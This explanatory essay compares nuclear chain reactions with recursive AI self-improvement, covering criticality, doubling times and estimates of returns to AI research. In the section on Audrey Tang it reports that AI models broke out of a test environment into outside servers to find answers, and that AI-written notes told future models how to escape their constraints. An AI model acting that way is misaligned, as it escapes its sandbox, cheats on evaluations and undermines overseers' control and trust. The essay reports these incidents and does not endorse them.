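# Chain reactions as an analogy for runaway AI progress: doubling times, control margins and the limits of the comparison

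## Nuclear chain reactions, self-improving AI and how the two came to be compared

A nuclear chain reaction is a process in which each atom that splits can cause others to split. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, which then do the same, with or without human help. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing compared minds to piles of uranium and asked whether a machine could be made to behave like a pile large enough for a reaction to keep growing. Since the 2000s other writers have made the same comparison with AI that improves itself. A very small change in the arrangement of a uranium pile can turn a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing, and several of these writers suspect that AI research has a similar tipping point. People would have to work for every step of progress until research passed that point, after which progress would sustain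 itself. The rapid rise in AI capability that followed is called an intelligence explosion.

Parts of the comparison are exact and parts are loose. Telling them apart takes a little physics.

### How a chain reaction grows

A uranium atom has a large nucleus that only just holds together. When a neutron (one of the two kinds of particle in atomic nuclei) strikes it, the nucleus may split into two smaller ones. This process, called fission, releases energy and two or three more neutrons. Physicists discovered fission in 1938 and the extra neutrons soon afterwards. According to the history site Atomic Archive, these discoveries together implied that enough uranium, suitably arranged, would keep a reaction going by itself.

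Many of the new neutrons cause no further fission. Some escape through the surface, and others are absorbed by atoms that don't split. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The pile is subcritical if k is below 1, and the reaction dies away. It is critical if k equals 1, and the reaction holds steady. It is supercritical if k is above 1, and the reaction grows. One way to raise k is to make the pile bigger, because a larger pile has less surface for its volume and so loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The mass at which k reaches 1 is called the critical mass. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942, was called a pile because it was a heap of black bricks and wooden timbers, and later reactors were called piles too.

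The growth law follows from the definition of k. If one generation contains N fissions, the next contains k times N, the one after that k² times N, and the nth contains kⁿ times N. To turn generations into seconds one needs a second quantity, the generation time T, which is the time from one fission to the next. The doubling time D is then the number of generations it takes for kⁿ to reach 2, multiplied by the length of each:

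D = T × ln 2 / ln k

If a reaction starts with 100 fissions, a k of 1.1 and a generation time of one second, the next two generations contain 110 and 121 fissions, and the tenth contains about 259. The reaction doubles every ln 2 / ln 1.1, or about 7.3, generations, which here takes 7.3 seconds. With k at 0.9, the same 100 fissions would dwindle to 35 by the tenth generation. If k is 1.1 but the generation time is a thousandth of a second, the reaction doubles every 7.3 milliseconds, or about 137 times a second. A real pile could not follow that curve for long before its fuel melted or flew apart.

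k determines whether the reaction grows, and T strongly affects whether anyone can respond in time. People often conflate the two when arguing about AI.

### What goes round the loop in AI

In AI, the counterpart of a fission is an improvement. Suppose a company has a model that can do some of the work of AI research. The model writes training code, runs experiments and finds a more efficient way to train. The company uses that method to train its next model, which is better at research and finds further improvements. Research ability feeds back into the process, as neutrons do in a reactor. The process also produces capability for everything else people use AI for, much as a reactor produces heat.

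Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress: better software, better chip technology and the production of more chips. The time per round differs between loops, since a programmer or a model can change an algorithm in an afternoon, while a chip factory takes years to build. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls this time the generation time, as physicists do, and considers it neglected in models of AI growth.

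The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the British statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, quote the passage with a proviso that later retellings tend to drop. Good wrote that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make only if it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

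Good had been developing this idea for some years. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) already proposed that a good enough machine would design a better one, at which point an "explosion" (his quotation marks) would occur. Good (1962) gave the steps in more detail in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. The first machine would have the latent intelligence of a small lizard. The next, at many times the expense, would have that of a baby, and a third, for a little more, that of the baby Newton. Its builders would then educate this third machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. His guess for the date was 1978. In a note to the essay, he explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever moved before. He did not refer to uranium, and the comparison with fission reached the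 subject by another route.

Good's argument has a gap when put in terms of a chain reaction. It shows that a machine good enough to design machines can design its own successor, but not that each round of design yields as much improvement as the last. Suppose the second machine is 10 percent better than the first, the third is 5 percent better than the second, and so on, with each gain half the one before. Every machine is better than its predecessor, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. An explosion requires gains that do not shrink this quickly, and whether they do is an empirical question that the definition of an ultraintelligent machine cannot settle.

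Good also wrote in 1962 that the loop could break because a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. This problem has no parallel in physics, because every turn of an AI loop depends on decisions by a company or a machine, while nuclear fission involves no decisions.

Writers today disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note by two researchers at an organisation that measures what AI models can do, distinguishes three uses of the term. Some people apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to the making of better models, some only to feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and some only to growth with no humans involved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which includes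 company data up to mid-2026, follows the third and strictest use, reserving the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The company, which makes the Claude models, adds that "we are not there yet". People at Anthropic still choose which problems matter and which results to trust. METR's researchers gave up on the term for technical purposes and ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

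Reactor terms help show how far apart these usages are. Any feedback at all corresponds to a k above zero, which even a pile that cannot sustain a reaction has. Growth faster than any exponential requires more than a k above 1, because the reaction grows only exponentially if k and T are constant. Either k has to rise or T has to shrink as the reaction proceeds. Full autonomy concerns who does the work in the loop, not how strong the loop is. Autonomy and strength go together in a pile, because the reaction needs no neutrons from outside once k reaches 1, but in AI one can occur without the other. Each generation of models could speed up the next by more than the last did, even in a laboratory where people still choose the experiments. A system that trained its successors without help could also get less and less from each round, and stall.

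### The comparison in its texts

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, used an atomic pile to answer an objection he traced to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. On that view, a machine responds for a while to an idea that a person injects and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing also compared the machine to "an atomic pile of less than critical size", where the injected idea corresponds to a neutron that enters from outside and sets off a disturbance that dies away. If the pile is large enough, however, the disturbance will very likely go on increasing until it destroys the whole pile.

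He applied this to minds. Most human minds seemed subcritical to him, meaning that an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A "smallish proportion" are supercritical and may turn a single idea into a whole theory made up of secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas. He thought animals' minds were very definitely subcritical. "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" he asked. He did not answer, and he warned readers that the passage was not a convincing argument but one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

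In Turing's analogy, the neutrons are ideas and the pile is a single mind, which stays the same size as the ideas multiply inside it. The present debate is about machines that build better machines, which his passage does not describe. A supercritical mind in his sense is a creative one, so a model that develops a long proof from a short question might already qualify without having improved itself. His analogy also allows only two outcomes, in which the reaction either dies out or destroys the pile. It leaves out the controlled critical reactor, which later writers would find the most instructive case. By 1950 physicists had been running piles for more than seven years without destroying any, because they could hold k at 1 by sliding neutron-absorbing material in and out.

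Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written on the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, compared the pile to Good's loop in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He took Good's idea to imply that an AI might make a huge jump in intelligence after it reached "some threshold of criticality". To show how such a jump could surprise experts, he quoted the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the hope of power from splitting atoms as "moonshine". Yudkowsky wrote that it then took laborious hours and weeks to fission a handful of nuclei. Nine years later, Fermi had a pile in which fissions set off further fissions.

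Nobody had discovered fission in 1933. Rutherford was judging other nuclear reactions, which did not sustain themselves, and he was right about those. He did not know that a process with a threshold at k = 1 existed, so he could not have misjudged what would happen as k approached it. The anecdote is therefore weak evidence that smooth progress can change abruptly, and better evidence that an expert can be confidently wrong about a whole field because one fact is missing.

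Yudkowsky returned to the pile in a November 2008 blog post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. It belongs to a long exchange with the economist Robin Hanson about how abruptly AI might advance, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The post distinguishes several ways steady effort can produce sudden results. In a cascade, one thing leads to a different thing, as when farming led to trade, trade to records of debt, and records of debt to writing. In a cycle, the output of a repeatable process becomes its own input. An insight is a piece of knowledge, such as Newton's calculus, that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve.

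The pile is his example of a cycle. He wrote that a process repeating the same step behaves smoothly in one sense, as one might expect, but that there is an enormous difference between a k of 0.9994 and a k of 1.0006, the value at which Fermi ran the Chicago pile. The two numbers differ by only about one part in 800. Under the growth law, though, over 10,000 generations a reaction at the lower value shrinks to a quarter of one percent of its starting size, while one at the higher value grows 400-fold.

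Yudkowsky then limited the comparison. Every fission of a uranium nucleus is much like every other, so a physicist can calculate the rate of growth. Discoveries are all different, and a programmer, human or artificial, cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code again and again but has to invent a new one each time. For that reason, Yudkowsky wrote, a self-improving AI would not be directly analogous to a uranium heap with its almost perfectly smooth exponential rise. He kept the comparison as an approximation. If improvements trigger further improvements with great regularity, an observer who ignores the details might ask, "What is the AI's average neutron multiplication factor?"

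The concession is a large one, because Fermi could calculate uranium's k from the material and its arrangement before the last bricks were laid. An AI's k, if it has one, is an average over unlike events, so people can know it only after those events have happened, and it can change over time. It may fall as researchers use up the easy improvements, or jump when somebody has an insight of the kind the same post describes. *The Low Hanging Fruit of AI Self Improvement*, a forum post that also borrows the reactor term, includes such changes in its account. AI is at first too weak to help, then becomes "super-critical", with each unit of intelligence put into the work returning more than one unit of performance, and finally runs short of further improvements. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) restated the matter as open questions about "returns on cognitive reinvestment",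 and economists have since tried to estimate a similar quantity, the returns to software research.

Readers of the 2008 post had seen the difficulty straight away. One of them, Tyrrell, agreed that the pile shows how a cycle can cause a sudden change, but could not see what it established that Hanson would dispute. Tyrrell noted that Fermi had used a powerful model to predict that something momentous would happen between layers 56 and 57 of his pile. In the AI debate, Tyrrell said, Hanson was the one with a model, and his economic reasoning gave Yudkowsky's scenario a low probability. Another reader thought this too generous to Hanson, who had drawn a rough line through a few episodes of history, whereas Fermi had described a precise mechanism, predicted its consequences and confirmed them by experiment. But Yudkowsky had no mathematical or physical model either, this reader added, so he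 was arguing only that a takeoff was plausible. That seems a fair verdict on the post. The pile proves that a smooth mechanism can produce an abrupt result, but it leaves open whether AI research works that way.

By the middle of the next decade, the comparison was familiar enough for people to misremember it. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) distinguishes two sudden changes in nuclear technology. One occurs in a single pile, where adding material does little until the pile reaches critical mass, after which the reaction moves much faster than the people who assembled the pile. The other is a historical jump in the power of explosives. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 about 5 million times.

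Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, argued that the chain reaction does not explain the historical jump in explosive power, since older explosives also work by chain reactions, though chemical ones. The bombs of 1945 used a new source of energy. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and nothing in nature falls in between. Grace also considered whether the need for a critical mass caused the jump by preventing anyone from building weaker nuclear weapons first. This can explain at most a tiny part of it, because nobody knew that concentrating fissile uranium mattered until fission was discovered, less than seven years before the first bomb went off. Even if weapons had strengthened evenly over those years, they would still have made about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

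Only the behaviour of the single pile bears on self-improvement, because only there does the output of one step cause the next. The jump in explosive power came from the difference between two sources of energy, and Grace saw no obvious analogue to it in AI. The atomic bomb's sudden arrival therefore doesn't support the claim that powerful AI will arrive suddenly. Her argument doesn't affect the comparison between the pile and self-improvement. A later AI Impacts page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, adds that, strictly speaking, this kind of feedback produces no break in the curve, because each step is only a little faster than the one before. If the growth rate rose far enough and soon enough, people living through it might not notice the difference.

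Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the comparison its widest audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement, argues against taking reassurance from steady trends, such as the regular growth in the length of task that AI models can complete. Adding a little more uranium moves k smoothly from just below 1 to just above it, and the outcome is completely different even though no new kind of neutron appears. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a "threshold effect" and think AI will probably show one.

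Their main evidence comes from biology. A human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times larger, yet only humans have been to the moon. This suggests that a modest change in a mind can have large effects. But this threshold differs from the one in a nuclear pile. No early human redesigned its own brain and passed the design on, so the comparison between species tells us little about whether improvements to AI will lead to further improvements. In their account, the loop of AIs building smarter AIs is a separate point, one of perhaps a dozen possible causes of a threshold. They also say that nobody knows where the thresholds lie, and that their central argument doesn't depend on them, because in their view AI that surpassed people slowly would be just as deadly. Thresholds matter to them because crossing one would shorten the time people have to act.

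In July 2026, *Has AI Gone Critical* considered whether current AI systems had reached the equivalent of critical mass. The short text, which Yu-Tang You compiled from an interview with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, first explains that uranium at critical mass sustains its reaction "with no further push from outside". AI is usually understood to reach the equivalent point when a model can train a stronger successor without human help and that successor can build a stronger one still. Earlier that month, OpenAI had shown a large model carrying out the final stage of a smaller model's training, and many people wondered whether AI had reached this point. By the definition Tang gave, it had not, because the successor must be stronger than the model that trained it.

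Tang then applied the term to something else. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models, during a cybersecurity test, had broken out of the closed test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and data, to look for the answers. Tang argued that the critical point AI had actually crossed was whether it would still follow the rules humans had set for the exam. This may well be the more urgent worry, but it is no longer criticality in the physicist's sense, because rule-breaking has a k only if one breach makes further breaches more likely. The interview mentions one possible example, which Tang does not develop. According to a report citing sources who spoke to Reuters, OpenAI had found notes in its infrastructure, written by AI, telling future versions how to escape their constraints. Tang does not think a runaway is inevitable, and ends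 by advising businesses to ask what a reactor operator might also ask, which is how quickly they would know that something had gone wrong and whether they can pause the system and roll it back at any time.

### Four claims that need separate tests

Across these texts the pile supports four different claims about AI, and a reader can accept one and reject the next.

In his 2008 texts, Yudkowsky relies most on the claim that there is a sharp threshold, where a small further advance makes progress self-sustaining instead of dependent on outside effort. This claim is about k and implies nothing about speed. An AI loop with a k of 1.1 and a generation time of one year would be supercritical but would still take more than seven years to double its output.

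Another claim is that the process would move too fast for people to react, as in Grace's description of the pile. Whether it would depends on the doubling time, and therefore on T as well as k. To judge this, we need to know how long a round of AI improvement takes, including training runs, experiments and any wait for new chips, and how quickly companies and governments can notice a change and act on it.

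The claim that the control margin is narrow comes mainly from Yudkowsky and Soares. The control margin is the range between a reaction that just sustains itself and one that grows too fast to control. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another part of the supplement, puts it at about 0.65 percent of k for a uranium reactor. That figure comes from a peculiarity in how uranium releases its neutrons, not from the growth law, so AI could have a threshold and a short doubling time and still have a wide margin or none.

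The same authors use the Chicago pile to argue that people must understand such a process before they start it. In their telling, Fermi's knowledge prevented a disaster that rulebooks and inspectors would not have prevented. Yudkowsky (2006), in the introduction to the draft of his chapter, had already conceded that AI has no precise, well-confirmed model of the kind physicists use to rule out accidents, and he counted this as a reason for more worry. The strength of the claim about prior understanding depends on the other three claims. If the threshold is gradual, the growth slow and the margin wide, engineers can learn as they go, as they have with most machines. They need the theory in advance to the extent that a small step could leave them unable to correct a mistake.

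## The threshold: when each step causes more than one further step

A pile of uranium always has a few neutrons that do not come from the chain reaction. Some come from uranium nuclei that split spontaneously, and experimenters can add more with a separate neutron source. These extra neutrons keep some fission going even when k is below 1, and the pile's level of activity shows how close k is to 1.

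Suppose the source triggers S fissions in every generation. Those cause k × S fissions in the next generation, k² × S in the one after, and so on. At any moment the pile contains the newest batch of S fissions, the descendants of the previous batch, the descendants of the batch before that, and so on back. If k is below 1, the older batches fade fast enough for the total to settle at a fixed number per generation:

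N = S / (1 − k)

Physicists call this subcritical multiplication. A pile with a k of 0.9 multiplies its source by 10, a k of 0.99 gives 100, and a k of 0.999 gives 1,000. Without the source, the reaction in each of these piles dies out. At a k of exactly 1, no batch fades, so the total rises by S every generation. Above 1, each batch grows, and the source soon makes no difference.

The table shows the number of fissions per generation, as a multiple of S, in four piles from the moment the source goes in.

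| k | 10th generation | 100th generation | 1,000th generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 63 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | 170 | 2.1 million |

At the tenth generation, the piles at k = 0.99 and k = 1.01 differ by about 9 percent, too little for a crude instrument to detect. By the thousandth, the first has levelled off and the second is more than 20,000 times as active. A tiny increase in k past 1 therefore abruptly changes where the pile ends up, though at first it hardly affects the pile's activity.

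Fermi's team crossed this threshold in Chicago by drawing a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile a little at a time. As Yudkowsky recounts, the neutron level rose after each pull before the last and then flattened at a new steady value. The last pull moved the rod only another twelve inches, but this time the level kept rising.

### The growth equation for AI software

Human researchers are the nearest thing AI has to an outside source. Suppose a company's staff find 100 improvements a year, and every improvement lets the company's models find half a further improvement on average. The calculation used for the pile gives a total of 200 improvements a year. If each improvement led to 0.9 of a further one, the total would be 1,000. In both cases, improvements would eventually stop without the staff. The models could carry on alone only if each improvement led to more than one further improvement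 on average.

Since improvements are too unlike one another to count, economists track the state of the software instead. Let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a given chip can do. If a new algorithm gets the same results from half the computing, A has doubled. The standard equation for how A grows is

dA/dt = c × L^p × A^(1−h)

The left side is the speed at which A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent p, which is at most 1, describes how well research effort adds up when people work in parallel. If p is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 52 percent faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent h describes how fast new ideas get harder to find. If h is 0.4, the percentage rate at which the same team improves A falls by 24 percent when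 A doubles.

With a fixed human workforce, percentage growth always slows down. The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe technology in general, where growth had clearly not slowed to near zero. According to Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Jones's explanation was that better technology had allowed the population to grow exponentially, which in turn drove exponential growth in technology.

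AI that can do the research itself changes what L is. The research labour is now the number of chips, C, multiplied by the work each chip can do, so L = C × A. With the stock of chips fixed, the equation becomes

dA/dt = c × C^p × A^(1+p−h)

and dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = c × C^p × A^(p−h)

Everything on the right is constant except A. As the software improves, the growth rate rises if p is larger than h and falls if p is smaller. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays the same and A grows exponentially. The threshold is therefore p = h, or r = 1, where r = p/h.

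If research labour grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at r times that rate, so r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does the research, each doubling of A doubles the available labour, which produces r further doublings of A, just as each fission causes k further fissions.

The sources use different notation. Ord, following Jones, writes lambda for p and beta for h. He also uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + p − h. If p is 0.6 and h is 0.4, Ord's r is 1.2 while p/h is 1.5. Both pass 1 when p exceeds h, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, call the ratio p/h "returns to software R&D" and also ask whether it is greater or less than one.

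The equation describes something narrower than an "intelligence explosion". A measures efficiency, so a rising A means more or faster copies of the same researcher, not necessarily cleverer ones. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He regards it as a lower bound on what could happen, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would where that was more effective.

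### An example on each side of the threshold

Suppose an AI does all of a company's software research, A doubles in the first six months, and p is 0.6. The next table compares three values of h.

| | h = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | h = 0.6 (r = 1) | h = 0.8 (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6 months | 6.9 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 6 months | 10.4 months |
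| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 20.9 months |
| All ten doublings | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |

With h at 0.4, each doubling takes 2 to the power h − p, or about 0.87, times as long as the last, which is 13 percent less time. Because the times shrink by a constant factor, infinitely many doublings take a finite total of 6 / (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months, at which point the model reaches infinity. With h at 0.8, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last, and the model never reaches infinity.

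Economists and physicists take the infinity to mean that the equation must fail by that point. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite, and shows that it could not if every round of the loop took at least some minimum time. Such a model can still describe a period of history. Ord cites a 1993 paper in which the economist Michael Kremer found that, over roughly a million years, the human population's percentage growth rate had been about proportional to its size, which produces the same kind of accelerating curve. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s, so the model stopped fitting long before the curve reached infinity.

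The values in the table lie well away from the threshold, and the two sides are much harder to tell apart close to it. If h stays at 0.6 and the first doubling still takes six months, a p of 0.63 gives an r of 1.05, and a p of 0.57 gives an r of 0.95. A goes to infinity after about 24 years in the first case but never in the second. Yet the first ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take 55 months in the first case and 66 in the second. If software had room for only a thousandfold improvement, people living through it would find it hard to say which side of the threshold they had been on, and the difference would not matter much to them.

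The value of r doesn't determine how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after AI can do all the work, it will supply orders of magnitude more research labour than people do now. Their ballpark estimate is that software efficiency might then double every month or two instead of every six months. This jump comes from L alone and doesn't require r to be above 1. If it cut the first doubling to a month and a half, ten doublings would take about 30 months with r at 0.75, compared with 35 months for a company with an r of 1.5 and a slower start. A loop below the threshold could therefore still transform the field within a few years.

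### Where the likeness holds and where it fails

AI research with r below 1 keeps advancing, whereas a subcritical pile without a source dies out. In the example with h at 0.8, A grows without limit in the model, eventually like the fifth power of time, although its percentage growth keeps falling. A pile uses up its neutrons and must replace every one to keep the reaction steady, but a better algorithm stays in use. The models that run on it will be just as good at research next month even if they find nothing new.

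The two also differ above the threshold. The reaction in a supercritical pile with a constant k grows exponentially, whereas AI research grows exponentially when r is exactly 1, and its doubling time shortens with each cycle when r is above 1. This is because k determines whether the number of fissions falls, holds steady or rises, while r determines whether the growth rate does. If AI research were to "go critical", it would already be growing, and its growth rate would change from falling to rising.

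Fermi's team raised k by adding layers to the pile. An AI company can move towards the threshold by having its models do more of the research. It can't raise p and h just by buying more chips, because they depend on how hard the research is and how well it divides among workers. A simple way to represent the models' contribution is to give AI labour a weight f in the total, with f at 0 when people do everything and at 1 when models do. If the human workforce stays fixed, progress accelerates when f × r > 1. With an r of 1.5, that would happen once f passed two-thirds, well before full automation. The product f × r can rise gradually month by month, as k did in Chicago, and can pass 1 without any dramatic change that day.

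If r is below 1, though, no amount of automation can bring f × r to 1. Similarly, a lump of natural uranium metal cannot sustain a chain reaction at any size, because too many of its neutrons end up in nuclei that do not split. Fermi needed graphite to slow the neutrons before extra bricks could help. Whether the software loop can reach the threshold therefore depends on r, which people have tried to measure.

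### Estimates of r

Yudkowsky set out several arguments in 2013, before there were measurements. One, for what he called an "intelligence fizzle", is that most hard problems need exponentially more computing for each further step in performance, so millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only logarithmically more than one. In the growth equation this amounts to a p close to zero, which puts r below 1 for almost any h. Another argument is that the world economy, which is full of clever people reinvesting their discoveries, has grown roughly exponentially for decades, which suggests a k slightly above 1. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.

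The economic argument is weaker than it looks, for the reason Jones gave. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, technology will too, at any value of r, so we can infer little from a steady exponential in the past about what would happen if technology began to supply its own researchers. One has to compare how fast output grew with how fast research effort grew.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, at the research group Epoch AI, produced a set of estimates in 2024 that later work builds on. For several kinds of software, they compared the gains in efficiency with the growth in research effort behind them. Forethought gives the range of results as 0.8 to 3.5 doublings of output per doubling of input, which is mostly above 1.

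Eth and Davidson collected more detailed evidence on the output side. In the studies they cite, training efficiency doubled every 9 to 16 months for image recognition, every 4 to 6 months for machine translation, and every 4 months for the game of Go. For language models, it doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. The price of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, but some of that drop came from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. They took roughly the midpoint of the two language model figures, about six months. For the input side, they used the number of human researchers in the field as a stand-in for effort. They concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than effort, which would put r above 1.

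Suppose, for illustration, that research effort doubles once a year. Then r is 2 if software efficiency doubles every six months, 2.4 if it doubles every five months, and 0.86 if it doubles every 14 months. The statistical uncertainty about language models is therefore enough to put r on either side of the threshold of 1. It is also uncertain whether headcount is a good measure of research effort.

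Headcount may be a poor measure of research effort. A field can double its headcount by hiring people who contribute little, in which case effort has grown more slowly than the count suggests and the true r is higher than estimated. Researchers also had far more chips to experiment with each year, and if the chips account for some of the progress, the r for research labour alone is lower. Eth and Davidson point out that efficiency also leaves out new abilities, which they consider much more important than doing old tasks more efficiently. Counting new abilities would raise r, but nobody has a good unit for them.

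In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to allow for such things. After including kinds of progress other than efficiency and making further adjustments, they arrived at a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They also say that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on Epoch AI's 2024 estimates, so neither independently confirms the other. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. These put a good deal of probability on an r above 1, but their ranges also extend below 1, and the article calls the available measures of inputs and outputs "very imperfect".

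All of these figures come from research communities of human size, but the forecast applies them to a much larger one. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes this extrapolation. The standard models assume that p stays the same however many researchers there are, so that going from ten million to twenty million helps as much, in proportion, as going from ten to twenty. The article calls this implausible because at some point people and models run out of useful tasks to do at the same time. In the example above, with h at 0.4, if the number of AI researchers grew so large that p fell from 0.6 to 0.3, r would fall from 1.5 to 0.75 and progress would slow down instead of accelerating. The author still thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion of some kind.

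Forethought puts the chance that the software loop alone would accelerate at about 50 percent, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. That seems about right, because the central estimates are above 1 but the errors are large, and some of the known objections would raise the estimates while others would lower them. Ord warns that every loop of this kind is "exquisitely sensitive" to small differences near the borderline, and the measurements are rough. A physicist with the same relative uncertainty about a pile could not tell whether the next layer of bricks was safe.

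### Loops that feed one another

The threshold of r = 1 assumes that only software improves. The other two loops that Forethought distinguishes, better chip technology and the production of more chips, could run alongside the software loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, analyses a network of research fields linked by two channels. In the technological channel, a discovery in one field makes research in others more productive. In the economic channel, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, which the paper defines as faster than exponential, if the two channels together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

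Suppose there are two feedback loops, with AI doing both software and chip research, and the AI labour available to each grows in proportion to C × A, where C is total computing and A is how efficiently software uses it. Each time AI labour doubles, software efficiency doubles r₁ times and chip performance doubles r₂ times, where r₁ and r₂ are the returns to research in each field. Labour is proportional to the product of the two, so it doubles r₁ + r₂ times, and the threshold is r₁ + r₂ = 1. If the returns are 0.75 for software and 0.5 for chips, neither loop could accelerate by itself, but together they can, because the returns add up to 1.25.

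Two lumps of fissile material, each well below critical size, can become critical when someone moves them close enough together for neutrons from one to cause fissions in the other, so people who handle such material have to keep the pieces apart. In the same way, AI software research that is subcritical on its own could become critical in combination with other processes that feed into it. An analyst who examined only the software research would miss this.

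The data on chips seem to favour acceleration. Forethought reports that computing per dollar historically doubled about five times when all the inputs to hardware research doubled. The figure for research labour alone would be lower, and it will fall as chips approach physical limits. Forethought puts the chance that software and chip technology would jointly accelerate at about 75 percent, and at about 90 percent if robots also make the chips. The argument about robots hardly needs data, because if robots can build and run everything that goes into making robots, twice as many robots will make new ones twice as fast, as long as there are enough raw materials.

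Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation matched to recent trends in AI. When they fully automated software research and automated only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as the automation of tasks advanced fast enough. The six-year figure depends on the simulation's settings and is not a sound basis for planning. The more useful result is that a little automation elsewhere can have a large effect when the software loop is already near its threshold, just as adding 0.05 to an r of 0.96 would take it past 1.

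If software alone falls short of the threshold but the combined loops reach it, progress would still accelerate. It would start at a pace closer to that of ordinary industry, because the larger loops are slower.

### The pile that was almost critical

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, argued about how much warning such a threshold would give. Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* prompted the debate. He expected incredibly powerful AI to arrive in a world that already had very powerful AI, because whoever can build a remarkable machine could have built a slightly worse one a little earlier. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, predicting that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he forecast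 that world output, which now takes about 25 years to double, would double within four years before it ever doubled within one.

Yudkowsky answered with the example of the Chicago pile. An almost critical pile had existed before the critical one, he wrote, but only an hour before. People had built other nuclear apparatus earlier, but none that yielded much power, and the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes had not been slightly slower aeroplanes. On self-improvement, he returned to his 2008 point about the gap between a k just below 1 and a k just above it. He argued that one can always point to some forerunner afterwards, but that it need not have had a noticeable effect on the world or have come early enough to be useful.

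Yudkowsky's example proves that the existence of a slightly weaker version guarantees neither a slightly smaller effect nor a long warning. This refutes the claim that smooth inputs logically imply smooth outcomes. The one-hour interval, however, depended on how fast Fermi's team pulled out the rod, not on the physics of neutrons. If they had pulled it out by an inch a year, the pile would have stayed almost critical for years. For AI, the corresponding interval depends on how fast f × r rises, and Yudkowsky's comparison gives no figure for that.

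The almost critical pile was also conspicuous. At a k of 0.999 it multiplies its source a thousandfold, and anyone with a neutron counter could see it approaching the threshold. This supports a version of Christiano's view. In the scenario he described in the chat, AI at some point makes the whole research effort, people and machines together, twice as productive. Productivity doubles again perhaps six months later, then again after three more months, and so on. The curve is as explosive as any that Yudkowsky drew, since the intervals add up to a finite time, but it passes through a stage in which AI already matters a great deal to research and people still do much of it.

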